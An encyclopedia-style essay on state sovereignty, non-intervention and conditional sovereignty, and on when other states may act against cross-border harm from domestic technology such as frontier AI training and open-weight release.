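# State sovereignty and outside action against cross-border harm from domestic technology, with the case of AI

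## Sovereignty, cross-border harm and the kinds of outside action

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its territory and people without direction from outside. This right can conflict with preventing cross-border harm, meaning damage that activity in one country does to people in another. A smelter, a reactor or a data centre can be legal where it stands and still endanger people across a border, and their governments may want it to stop. International lawyers and political philosophers have long argued about how far those governments may go beyond asking. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models and these models affect people everywhere.

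Supporters of national control hold that each state should decide its own technology policy, even if others dislike or fear the effects. Under the opposing idea of conditional sovereignty, a state has a right against interference only while, and only to the extent that, it performs the functions that justify that right. Much of the disagreement depends on what sovereignty includes.

### Authority inside, independence outside

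The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* adopts the usual definition of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, which is more than the power to make people obey. Inside its borders, the state makes and enforces the law, and no other body outranks it. It is also independent, which means outsiders may not interfere in how it governs. In 1928, an arbitrator at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, hearing a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas, defined independence as the right to perform the functions of a state in some part of the globe and to keep every other state from performing them there.

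The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* compares a state's rights over its territory with property, which lawyers treat as a bundle of separate rights. The central right is to make and enforce law. Control of resources, control of borders and a claim against interference usually come with it, but a state can hold some of these rights without the others. Members of the European Union's Schengen area, for example, keep wide powers to legislate but have no border checks with one another. A state could likewise lose one particular freedom, such as allowing a certain kind of AI model on to the internet, and keep its other rights, so a dispute about dangerous technology is not necessarily a dispute about whether a country is sovereign.

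In current policy, the popular phrase "AI sovereignty" mostly refers to control over computing supplies, which a state can lack while holding every legal right a state can have. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, describes the European Union using the phrase for limits on foreign cloud providers and Malaysia using it for a policy of hosting American and Chinese data centres side by side. Following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, Huynh also separates authority from control. India's government has the legal authority to ban illegal images from social platforms, but it does not run the private systems that would have to catch them. A government that fails to stop harm may therefore be unable to stop it rather than unwilling.

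### Sovereign equality and non-intervention

The basic rules are in Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so the smallest state has the same legal standing as the largest. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) lists what sovereign equality includes. Each state may freely choose its political, social, economic and cultural system. Each must also keep its international obligations and live in peace with other states, though defenders of sovereignty quote these duties less often.

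Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to the peace.

Article 2(7), as worded, restrains the United Nations but not its member states. States are bound by the rule of non-intervention, which forbids them to coerce one another on matters each is entitled to decide for itself. The rule is part of customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are legally obliged to do it. Governments disagree about its basis in the Charter. Australia finds it in Article 2(7), while Germany derives it from sovereign equality, holding that the Charter never states it explicitly.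 Both positions appear in *Prohibition of intervention*, a collection of national statements kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre.

Lawyers quote the definition of prohibited intervention from the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judgment on American support for the contra rebels. As the CCDCOE reproduces it, an intervention is prohibited if it bears on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion. The Netherlands takes coercion to mean compelling a state to do what it would not otherwise choose to do, but concedes that the precise definition is not yet settled. Canada and Germany exclude criticism and persuasion, and Germany excludes even sharp criticism.

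Disputes about technology depend mostly on what a state "may decide freely". If a state has a legal duty to keep activities on its soil from badly hurting foreigners, it is not free to break that duty, and pressure to make it comply does not obviously count as intervention. A defender of national control can reply that industrial policy is the kind of choice the Court had in mind, since the Court named the economic system as an example.

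### Sovereignty was never unlimited

The idea that sovereignty has limits is older than human rights law, though many people believe that states could once do whatever they liked at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Bodin, the French thinker whose 1576 work was the first to treat sovereignty at length, held that natural and divine law bound the sovereign. Hugo Grotius, Alberico Gentili and Francisco Suárez went further and thought that neighbouring princes might discipline a cruel one. No clause in the treaties of the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 sets up a system of sovereign states, though textbooks treat the peace as the start of that system, and a growing number of scholars want to discard the story. Luke Glanville's book *Sovereignty and the Responsibility to Protect*, as summarised in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room*, finds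 that sovereignty has always carried responsibilities, though their content has changed.

This history gives critics of sovereignty less support than they sometimes want. No human judge could enforce Bodin's limits on sovereign power, and most of the history concerns how rulers treat their own subjects, not what they owe to foreigners.

The Palmas award deals more directly with foreigners. The arbitrator wrote that a state's exclusive right over its territory comes with a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including their integrity in peace and war. He reasoned that sovereignty divides the world's space among nations so that some minimum of protection exists everywhere, and that a state that excludes the others must therefore provide that protection itself.

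Beverley and Limbaugh (2025), in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty*, argue that the United Nations works with this limited kind of sovereignty, which requires sufficient but not absolute authority and independence. Absolute sovereignty would permit a state to enslave its own people, and so destroy the self-determination that sovereignty is meant to protect. A believer in national control can accept all of this, because showing that a right has limits does not show that a holder who crosses them forfeits the right, or who may act in response.

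### Why harm from technology is a hard case

A dangerous technology is harder to classify than an invasion, because nothing crosses a border until the harm does. The activity is domestic, a private company often runs it, and it may break neither domestic nor international law. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting international law, wrote rules for activities that are "not prohibited by international law" but risk significant physical harm abroad.

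The incentives are also lopsided. Jobs, tax revenue and military advantage go mainly to the host country, whose voters can weigh these benefits against their own risks. Foreigners who bear part of the risk have no vote there. They may also have little chance of compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that research on responsible AI has advanced on preventing harm but done comparatively little on liability after harm occurs. Both governments can appeal to sovereignty, the host citing its right to govern and the victims' state citing its own integrity.

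The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) is a compromise. Under it, a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory is "not unlimited", and states likely to be harmed have a say in how the host state manages the risk but cannot veto the activity. These rules elaborate the no-harm rule, a state's legal duty to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this rule to threats to life from AI.

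How strong a complaint outsiders have depends on the host state's own part in the matter:

- **Harm a state does.** Its intelligence service uses an AI model to break into the computers of a foreign hospital.
- **Harm a state tolerates.** A criminal group does the same from its territory, and the government knows, could act, and does not. The 1970 declaration deals with one kind of toleration: states may not acquiesce in organised activity on their soil that is directed towards violent civil strife or terrorism in another state.
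- **Mere risk.** A company is building something that has hurt nobody and perhaps never will. The Commission counted even "ultra hazardous" activities here, those whose danger rarely materialises but would be grave if it did.

Fears about the most advanced AI are largely about risk rather than harm that has already occurred. Risk alone is the weakest basis for a complaint, but if the fears are right, it is the only basis available in time to prevent the harm. The categories also overlap. A government that does nothing about a credible warning is tolerating a risk, which is less serious than tolerating harm, and from abroad a government that is unable to act can look like one that is indifferent.

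### The forms of outside action

Outside action is anything other states do, without a state's consent, to change its conduct. In rough order of severity:

1. **Protest.** A government objects, privately or in public, and asks for a change.
2. **Refusal of trade.** It stops selling something the other state wants, such as advanced computer chips, or stops buying from it.
3. **Sanctions.** A group of states or an international organisation imposes penalties, for instance by freezing assets or banning travel.
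4. **Countermeasures.** A state that has suffered a legal wrong suspends an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer, in order to make the wrongdoer comply; the act would otherwise be unlawful, and it must stop short of force.
5. **Sabotage.** Agents or hackers secretly damage or disable equipment, buildings or software.
6. **Force.** Armed forces attack, with anything from a single strike on a data centre to an invasion.

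This order does not reflect which actions are legal. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) distinguishes countermeasures from merely unfriendly acts, such as cutting diplomatic contacts, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo. A state may take such unfriendly steps unless it has promised not to. The Commission noted that "sanction" is an imprecise word. An asset freeze is called a sanction whether or not it breaks an obligation.

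The Nicaragua judgment shows how the categories apply in practice. The Court held that the United States broke the rule of non-intervention by arming and training the rebels, violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over its territory, and used unlawful force by attacking its ports. Laying mines in Nicaraguan waters broke all three of those rules, along with the freedom of peaceful shipping. The trade embargo of 1985 was also unlawful, but only because it breached the friendship and commerce treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

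The severity of an outside action is only a rough guide to the suffering it causes. A general embargo on a poor country can hurt far more people than a cyberattack that ruins one hall of servers.

### Justified, lawful, wise

People who argue about outside action often fail to separate three questions: whether the action is morally justified, given what it would prevent and whom it would hurt; whether international law permits it; and whether it is wise, meaning likely to work with tolerable consequences. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999 without the endorsement of the Security Council, and states have disputed the intervention's legitimacy and wisdom ever since. Someone can think, without contradiction, that it was right to protect the Kosovars, that the bombing was illegal, and that the precedent did more damage than the operation prevented.

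With technology too, whether an action is lawful, whether it is right and whether it would work are separate questions. An embargo on chips may be lawful but foolish if it drives the target to build its own chip industry out of reach of outside pressure. A strike on a laboratory might save many lives and still plainly breach Article 2(4). The answers do affect one another, since an action with no prospect of success is hard to justify morally when it hurts bystanders, and habitual law-breaking by strong states leaves everyone less safe. But an illegal action is not necessarily wrong, and a state does not gain a right to carry on just because outside action against it would fail.

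### Training and release

The AI models at issue are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, which start at random values. The model predicts something, typically the next word in a passage of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Computers repeat these steps over an enormous body of data for weeks or months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It rises with the number of weights and the amount of data. Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, so regulators use it as a rough stand-in for capability.

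The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can watch for misuse, cut a customer off or withdraw the model. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. In practice nobody can undo this, because copies soon exist on computers in many countries.

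Training and open-weight release are the two points at which outsiders could most usefully ask a state to stop. Training at the largest scale needs many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it happens in large buildings on some state's territory, and the worrying ability does not exist until training is well under way. Once the weights are openly released, no single government can hold the model back. Harm can also come from a developer's own use of an unreleased model, which can do damage abroad, or from the theft of weights that nobody meant to publish. A complaint made before training has to rest on a forecast, while one made before release can draw on tests of the finished model.

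### What a threshold has to specify

A threshold is a stated level of harm, risk, compute or capability at which a given response becomes permitted or required. It has to specify what to measure, what level counts, what response that level permits or requires, and who decides that a state has reached it. "No state should train dangerously powerful AI" specifies none of these. An example of a rule that covers all four could be "If a company trains a model with more than a stated number of operations and without an agreed inspection, other states may stop selling chips to its country once an international panel has confirmed the facts."

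The Commission's 2001 rules on prevention illustrate the first three parts. They cover the risk of physical harm across a border, they set the threshold at "significant", and the response they permit is a say in managing the risk. The Commission decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities because fast-changing technology would soon date it, and because the risk depends mainly on how, where and for what purpose someone carries out the activity. The same objection applies to any threshold set as a fixed number of computing operations. A vague word such as "significant" goes out of date less quickly than a number, but states can argue indefinitely about what it means.

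Who decides matters most when the permitted response is severe. International law has no general court that every state must obey, so the injured state makes the first judgment itself when it takes countermeasures. According to the International Law Commission, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk and may have to answer for its conduct if the assessment is wrong. With an AI training run, the company doing the training holds most of the evidence that could show whether an assessment is correct.

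## The view that sovereignty depends on performing its functions

A state forces everyone in its territory to obey its laws and tells everyone else to stay out. Supporters of conditional sovereignty argue that a state earns the right to do both by doing necessary work, chiefly protecting people's basic rights. Philosophers who write about territory call this view functionalism. Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, defends a version in which a state's rights over its territory depend entirely on how well it does what morality requires of it.

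### The argument in steps

Applied to cross-border harm, the strongest form of the argument runs as follows:

1. A state's right to exclude outsiders needs a justification, and the justification is that the state performs certain functions, above all protecting basic rights.
2. Foreigners have basic rights too, so one of those functions is to respect the rights of people abroad.
3. Since a state keeps foreign police and inspectors off its territory, it must itself restrain private parties there who seriously endanger people abroad.
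4. A state that could do these things and does not has a weaker claim against interference.
5. Outsiders may interfere only if nothing milder would work, and only if the damage they do is proportionate to the harm they prevent.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Altman and Wellman's *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009). They call a state legitimate if it is willing and able to protect its members against serious, recurring threats to a decent life, such as torture or arbitrary killing, and to refrain from imposing such threats on outsiders. They use most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a first approximation of the rights involved. In their view, a legitimate state has a right to govern its members, and outsiders have a duty not to interfere.

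States that pass this test have considerable protection from outside interference. Altman and Wellman compare them to competent parents whose neighbours know more about education. The neighbours would make better decisions about the children's schooling, but imposing those decisions would wrong the parents, however much the children might gain. Similarly, outsiders may not overrule a legitimate state just because they have a better policy. A state need not be a democracy to have this protection, and it need not hand powers to international bodies even if doing so would bring important advantages. Outsiders therefore may not override a legitimate state's foolish technology policy unless it threatens somebody's basic rights.

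Altman and Wellman also hold that only individuals matter in the end. When outsiders wrongly interfere in a state, they wrong its citizens, and the state has no interests of its own to set against the rights of foreigners. This makes it hard to defend serious harm abroad by appealing to sovereignty, because the appeal has to rest on the interests of people at home, and people abroad have the same kind of interests.

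Step 3 goes beyond their definition, which requires a state to protect its own members but only to refrain from threatening outsiders. Under that definition, a government that lets a private company endanger foreigners could say that it has imposed nothing on anyone. Step 3 therefore relies on the Palmas arbitrator's reasoning that exclusive control carries duties. Without that reasoning, the argument covers a government's own cyberattacks but not a dangerous private project that it allows.

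### Whether a legitimate state may do wrong

A state that passes the test overall may still make a seriously unjust decision. Wellman argued in a 2021 essay that legitimate states have no right to do wrong. In his view, the value of collective self-determination cannot give states a moral protection that individuals lack. Even if it could, he added, the protection would cover only injustices against a state's own citizens, not violations of outsiders' rights.

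He was criticising the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who maintains in *Reply to My Critics* (2021) that states sometimes do have a right against interference when their decisions depart from social justice, because a people has an important interest in governing itself through a legitimate procedure. An example in her *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* helps to explain this interest. Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their joint decision, even if the dean appointed the candidate Stilz preferred.

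Wellman and Stilz disagree mainly about injustice at home, and much less about harm abroad. Stilz distinguishes decisions that affect outsiders from decisions that significantly harm them or threaten their essential rights. In an example she takes from Robert Nozick, a woman who chooses among four suitors affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote. If the Navajo Nation chooses Navajo over English for its schools, English teachers may lose work, but the choice still belongs to the Navajo. Stilz holds, however, that no people is entitled to make decisions that significantly harm others. Both views therefore offer little support to a government that wants to defend activities that put people abroad in danger.

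Much then depends on when an effect counts as a harm. Under Stilz's distinction, foreign workers who lose business to another country's new industry look more like the English teachers, while people whose hospital stops working after a cyberattack have clearly suffered harm. Many complaints about technology fall between these cases.

Stilz also doubts that giving the victims a vote would reliably help. In her example, factories in Peru pollute Bolivia's air. If the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. A commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might produce a fairer result.

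### How much a failing state loses

Supporters of conditional sovereignty disagree about what follows when a state fails to perform its functions. On the harshest version, a state below some minimum standard loses its whole claim against interference. Altman and Wellman come close to this. They would permit armed intervention against an illegitimate state if the risk to human rights is not disproportionate to the violations that the intervention can be expected to avert. They conclude that most existing states have no right against armed intervention. Nearly all such wars would still be impermissible because they would be disproportionate, but an illegitimate state has no protection beyond this proportionality requirement.

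Taylor describes a problem with any single minimum standard. A low standard, such as keeping order, would fully protect an orderly government that commits atrocities. Under a high standard, a moderately unjust country would have no grounds for complaint if a better-governed neighbour peacefully annexed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even modest requirements of human rights and due process would have disqualified every state before the twentieth century. This makes it hard to say what specific wrong France did to Morocco by colonising it.

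On a narrower version of this view, a state loses protection only over the activity that causes the harm. In *Defining Down Sovereignty* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argues that states that do not or cannot stop terrorists from using their territory give up "the relevant part of their sovereignty claims". This fits the idea of sovereignty as a bundle of separate rights. But the narrow version limits only where outsiders may act, not how much force they may use, so taken alone it would allow them to bomb a factory over a small leak.

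Taylor proposes a sliding scale modelled on individual self-defence. A person who threatens someone becomes liable to defensive harm, meaning that he loses his right not to suffer it, but only in proportion to the threat. States likewise become liable to more interference as they commit or threaten more serious wrongs. A government might lose its right against economic sanctions but keep its right against military occupation. The scale would have many thresholds instead of one, though Taylor accepts that it is often hard to say where they lie.

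The scale includes two tests, proportionality and necessity. Proportionality compares an action with doing nothing, so breaking an attacker's arm is proportionate if he is trying to kill someone. Necessity compares the action with its alternatives, so breaking his arm is still wrong if breaking a finger would stop him just as well. When a state fails only because it lacks money, technology or trained people, the milder alternative is usually to help it. Taylor holds that such a state has forfeited nothing, because forfeiture requires a voluntary wrong. Section 1's distinction between inability and unwillingness is therefore important here, although Taylor concedes that real cases are hard to classify.

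Even when a state is liable to outside action, meaning that it has lost its right to object, the action may be wrong if the only effective option would do excessive harm to third parties. Taylor also accepts that outsiders may sometimes infringe a right that a state still has, for instance to save many innocent people from death. A poor country that cannot control a dangerous facility might have to accept some intrusion even if it has done nothing wrong.

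Philosophers also disagree about whether liability requires culpability or only moral responsibility for the threat. Suppose a government approves a research project after careful review and the project turns out to be dangerous. The government is not liable on the first view, because it was not at fault, but it may be liable on the second if it knowingly risked other people's safety. Functionalists need to choose between these views before they can apply the scale to new technology, where honest mistakes are likely.

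The narrow version and the sliding scale work best together, since the narrow version determines what outsiders may interfere with and the sliding scale determines how severely they may do so. Neither entitles outsiders to keep what they seize. Stilz and Taylor both discuss a hypothetical in which the United States justly occupies part of Germany in 1945, then annexes its zone and governs it well. Both think the annexation would be wrong, and Taylor argues that a functionalist can explain the duty to restore independence.

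### From responsibility to four crimes

The political version of the idea grew out of the civil wars and massacres of the 1990s. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996), the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng and his colleagues argued that a government must answer both to its own people and to other states. They held that if it falls short of internationally recognised standards at home, others have a right and even a duty to intervene. These standards included a just legal system, democratic freedoms, basic rights and general welfare. Etzioni objects that very few states would be safe from armed intervention under them.

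In 2001, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), which the Canadian government set up, published *The Responsibility to Protect*. The report described sovereignty as responsibility instead of control, including duties to other states. Under the report, each state has the main duty to protect its own population. If it is unwilling or unable to do so, the duty passes to the international community acting through the United Nations.

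The commission set a much higher threshold for military force, which was large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended". The word "apprehended" means that outsiders could act before the killing started. They would not have to show that the government intended it, because neglect or inability to act could also count.

At the 2005 World Summit, governments accepted a narrower version of the responsibility to protect. They limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and replaced "unable or unwilling" with a requirement that a state be "manifestly failing" to protect its population. In Etzioni's account, states should try political, economic and legal measures first and may use force only in extreme circumstances. In 2006 China's ambassador to the United Nations endorsed the principle for the four crimes but warned against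 expanding it. NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians, weakened support for the principle as a whole.

For cross-border harm, the main limit of the 2005 commitment is that it concerns what happens to a state's own population. The commission's broader language about external duties did not become a ground for collective action, so a government whose factories or computers endanger people abroad does not breach the commitment. Applying the responsibility to protect to such a case requires an analogy. Governments accepted conditional sovereignty in 2005 for a short list of atrocities, which is weak evidence that they would accept it for dangerous technology.

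### Extending the idea to harm abroad

In *A Duty to Prevent*, published before the summit, the American foreign policy scholars Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) made the first prominent attempt to extend the commission's principle. They proposed a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from governments that lack internal checks on their power, and presented it as a corollary of that principle. They reasoned that mass murder is equally terrible whether a government kills its victims one by one or all at once. The duty would apply even where a government had found a gap in the existing treaties and broken no rule.

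Their proposal would shift the burden of proof from the states with suspicions to the suspected state, which would allow early action. Most of that action would stop short of force. They list security guarantees, aid, financial penalties aimed at rulers, embargoes and the interception of weapons shipments. They say states should act through a global or regional organisation, and they limit the duty to cases where it can do some good, so it applies to North Korea under Kim Jong Il but not to China. *The duty to prevent*, a separate piece by Slaughter, compares the legal authority a country needs for military intervention with the warrant police need for a search.

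Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the Canadian-sponsored commission, rejected the extension. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) objected that it judges governments by what they are instead of what they do. He wanted general legal rules that apply equally to Norway and North Korea. He also thought that the proposal required too little evidence, a problem the failure to find weapons in Iraq had just shown, and that it allowed action without the Security Council too readily. He feared that widening the grounds for force would destroy the agreement his commission was trying to build.

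Evans also made the legal argument that the responsibility to protect filled a gap, because the UN Charter contained little about atrocities inside a country. The Charter already had rules for threats between countries, in its provisions on self-defence and Chapter VII. On this reasoning, states that face a dangerous foreign weapons programme can argue about how far those provisions reach without needing a new theory of sovereignty. Feinstein and Slaughter could reply that the Security Council often acts late or not at all, and that a recognised duty would press it to act sooner.

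The focus on internal checks also suits harm from technology poorly, because elections, courts and a free press mainly protect people at home. They do expose some dangers, and Feinstein and Slaughter are right that outsiders learn more about open societies. But voters in a democracy may knowingly support an industry that endangers foreigners, as the Peruvians do in Stilz's example.

For Etzioni, a state's duty to prevent transnational terrorism depends on what happens on its territory, not on its type of government. His central argument is that people who attack across a border cannot reasonably expect that border to protect them from a response. He adds that if soldiers could not claim this protection, attackers out of uniform cannot either. In his view, the weaker the evidence that a government controls the attackers, the more warning it should get and the more limited the strikes should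 be. The international community should act first, and the attacked country should act only if that fails.

Etzioni applies the duty even to governments that have tried and failed. In his view, if Pakistan made an honest effort to control the ungoverned parts of Waziristan, other states should not punish it with sanctions or aid cuts, but they could still strike terrorists there. He reasons that sovereignty means control, so a government that does not control an area has no sovereignty there to violate. He grants that international law does not accept this. Taylor thinks a blameless state keeps its rights, and he would ask whether outside help could stop the terrorists with less harm. Help seems the better first step when there is time for it. Etzioni's case is stronger once an attack is close, though strikes on thinly governed areas can also kill people who have no connection to the attackers.

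The broadest extension is Richard Haass's idea of "sovereign obligation", meaning what states owe to one another. In *World Order 2.0* (2017), Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that control over one's own territory no longer protects against dangers such as nuclear proliferation and climate change. *Paradigm Lost* (2017), a critical review of his book in Providence, explains that he separates obligations between states from responsibilities towards citizens. The reviewer finds this distinction strained, but it is useful for cross-border harm because it means that a humane democracy could fail in its obligations while a repressive state that endangered no foreigners could meet them.

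Reviewers differ on how conditional Haass makes sovereignty. According to the Providence review, he makes it depend on meeting obligations such as stopping terrorists, while Meirowitz (2017), in *A World in Disarray*, describes the obligations as a supplement to respect for borders. Meirowitz's reading is much milder, because a state that breaks a supplementary duty gives others grounds for complaint but keeps all its own rights. Haass called the project ambitious and wanted to start with conversations about it, which suggests he expected to build agreement before anyone enforced the obligations.

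### If every large state harms outsiders

Every large economy emits greenhouse gases that damage other countries. If a state loses its sovereignty by harming outsiders, no large state is sovereign, and the theory seems either absurd or useless. Critics can add that many of the governments most likely to enforce the theory would be among the offenders, a complaint often made in the dispute over Brazil's Amazon forest.

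This objection succeeds against the version on which a failing state loses all its sovereignty. Altman and Wellman can accept that most states lack a right against armed intervention, but then they have to rely on the harm war does to explain why nearly all states should be protected from it. Sovereignty ordinarily lets states with different values live next to one another without constantly having to justify themselves, and a right that almost no state holds cannot do that.

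The best reply uses the narrow version and the sliding scale. A driver who speeds loses the right not to pay a fine, but nobody thinks she loses her right not to be assaulted. If most drivers speed, then most are liable to fines, which is not absurd. Likewise, a state that emits heavily might have no right to complain about a tariff on its carbon-intensive goods but still have every right to complain about a blockade. Stilz reaches a similar result by a different argument. She holds that other states may require a self-governing people to join global institutions where its cooperation is essential to basic justice, such as on climate change, but that it keeps its right to govern itself in everything else.

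This reply weakens the view by replacing the claim that bad states stop being sovereign with limits on particular choices. A moderate supporter of national control could accept much of that and argue only about which harms count and who should judge them. The reply also doesn't address unequal power. A strong state and a weak one may be equally liable formally, but only the weak one is likely to face consequences, as the exemption for China in Feinstein and Slaughter's proposal illustrates.

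It is also not obvious that emissions belong at the mild end of the scale. Their total damage is very large, and a scale based only on total damage might justify harsh measures against the biggest emitters. The functionalist has to add that each state is responsible for its own share, and that force against one emitter would be a poor way to reduce damage to which all contribute. Both points are weaker when a single project could cause a catastrophe by itself, because one government could then prevent all of the harm, so its share of the responsibility is large and pressure on it might work. But emissions are already doing measurable damage, whereas the case against such a project usually rests on a prediction.

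## The case for national control

Defenders of national control can accept that states may treat foreigners badly, and that a government is making a dangerous mistake, and still hold that its own people should correct the mistake, because outsiders have less right to decide and usually know less. The best-known philosophical defence of this position concerns tyrannies and invasions, so it provides only part of the argument needed to defend national control of a risky domestic technology.

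### Walzer's presumption

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the political philosopher Walzer (1980) answers four critics who thought his theory of just war protected tyrants. He separates the question of whether a government represents its citizens, who may rebel if it does not, from the question of whether foreigners may attack it. Walzer thinks foreigners must presume a "fit" between the government and the community it rules, both out of respect for the community and because they know too little about its history, loyalties and resentments to judge for themselves. A state can therefore be illegitimate at home and still have a right against invasion, which protects far more states than Altman and Wellman's test does.

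Walzer illustrates this with the Nicaraguan revolution. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and won in the summer of 1979. In between, they brought other groups into their coalition, which required them to commit to the kind of government they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, that bargaining would have stopped, and the foreign power and its favourite faction would have decided the form of government.

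Walzer also imagines a repressive Algerian regime with deep roots in the country's religion and politics. Sweden has a chemical that would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if added to the water supply. He prefers Swedish politics but is still certain that the Swedes should not use it. Since nobody gets hurt, the objection has to be that the Algerians would lose a political life of their own.

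Foreigners may set the presumption aside in three situations: when a nation within a state is fighting for independence, when another power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government goes beyond ordinary oppression and massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people.

These arguments defend a people's freedom to settle its own institutions, and do not by themselves cover harm abroad. Walzer was also writing about military intervention, and says in a note that he does not mean to rule out every use of diplomatic or economic pressure. His point about knowledge can even favour outsiders, because Bolivians know more than Peruvians do about the air in Bolivia, even though they may misjudge Peruvian politics.

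Walzer also faces a democratic objection. Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, describes a view on which self-determination requires both freedom from interference and institutions through which people can shape their own affairs. If those institutions are missing, outside support for a democracy movement may promote self-determination. Walzer answers that no people ever chose its institutions freely from a full range of options, and that authoritarian institutions can still be a people's own. This is more convincing for a religion or a constitution than for a new technology. A handful of executives may have decided to train an AI model, and it is hard to see their decision as the expression of a historic community. A defender can reply that the community chose the laws that leave such decisions to companies, though often no legislature has considered the question.

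### Arguments that reach harm abroad

Other arguments for national control do apply across borders. One is that nearly every policy affects foreigners. When the American central bank raises interest rates, governments that borrowed in dollars pay more. A rich country that trains too few nurses hires them from poorer countries that need them. If being affected were enough to give outsiders a say, they would have a say in almost everything, and countries would no longer govern themselves.

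Defenders of the conditional view can answer with Stilz's distinction between affecting people and significantly harming them. A test limited to death, injury and serious physical damage would exclude most policies, including those on interest rates. This answer works, but it narrows what outsiders can complain about. They could object to a foreign AI model that helps someone make a pathogen, but not to one that merely gives its home country a commercial lead.

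A second argument starts from moral disagreement. Roth (2004), in *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, describes international order as a "bounded pluralism". States disagree persistently about what a just society looks like, so the law gives them equal standing and presumes that each will respect the outcome of the others' internal politics. This protects their independence, often at the expense of other values. Roth accepts that the bounds of this pluralism have narrowed since 1945, but he thinks states should override these protections only in a limited range of cases.

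Roth writes about how countries organise themselves internally, but a defender of national control can extend his reasoning to risk. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Many Germans think the danger is unacceptable and many French people think it is small, and neither view is unreasonable. If each government could enforce its view on the other, they would be in permanent conflict. Equal sovereignty lets them complain about each other's policies while continuing to trade and live as neighbours.

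But France and Germany can't each live by their own view of a reactor near the border. If it runs, the Germans live with a risk that the French chose, and if it closes, the French live with a German decision. Pluralism can't settle this without some rule about cross-border risks, and a rule that always favours the host isn't neutral. Roth's argument better supports a rule that states with different values could all accept. That would exclude a requirement of democracy, for instance, but not necessarily a duty to warn neighbours and take reasonable care.

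A third argument is that when outsiders stop an activity, local workers lose their jobs and local taxpayers lose revenue, though they had no part in making the demand. Poorer countries have argued this for decades. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, complained that rich countries wanted a direct say over the forests of poor ones at almost no cost to themselves. But people abroad had no part in accepting the risk either, so these local losses do not justify continuing the activity. They do give the host country a good claim to compensation when it is poor, when stopping is expensive, and when the countries making the demand grew rich by doing the same thing.

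### Strong judges and weak defendants

Many critics of conditional sovereignty think that even a well-designed test fails when somebody has to apply it. In *Dangerous duties*, Cunliffe (2010) argues against the responsibility to protect. The duty to rescue a population falls on the whole international community, so no particular state has to carry it out. States will therefore act when it suits them, and the states able to act at a distance are the powerful ones. He thinks this is worse than the older "right" of humanitarian intervention, because a state that claimed a right aroused suspicion about its motives, whereas a state that invokes a duty can say it is acting for humanity. He compares losing the presumption against interference to losing the presumption of innocence.

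Cunliffe also thinks the doctrine damages domestic politics. A government that has to satisfy foreign powers becomes responsible "for" its people, as a guardian is for a child, when it ought to be responsible "to" them. That is a serious objection to outside supervision of how a government treats its own citizens. It is much weaker for harm abroad, because a government can be fully accountable to its own voters and still harm foreigners, to whom it was never responsible.

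Moses (2012), in *Sovereignty as irresponsibility?*, objects that supporters of the responsibility to protect treat sovereignty as a legal status and pay too little attention to power. He contrasts them with Thomas Hobbes, Carl Schmitt and Hans Morgenthau, for whom the sovereign is whoever in fact has unlimited power to decide. He thinks the problem is worst in two of the doctrine's criteria for military action, approval by the right authority and reasonable prospects of success. The permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves, and an attack on any well-armed state has poor prospects. A test that includes both criteria will therefore exempt the strongest states, however much harm they do.

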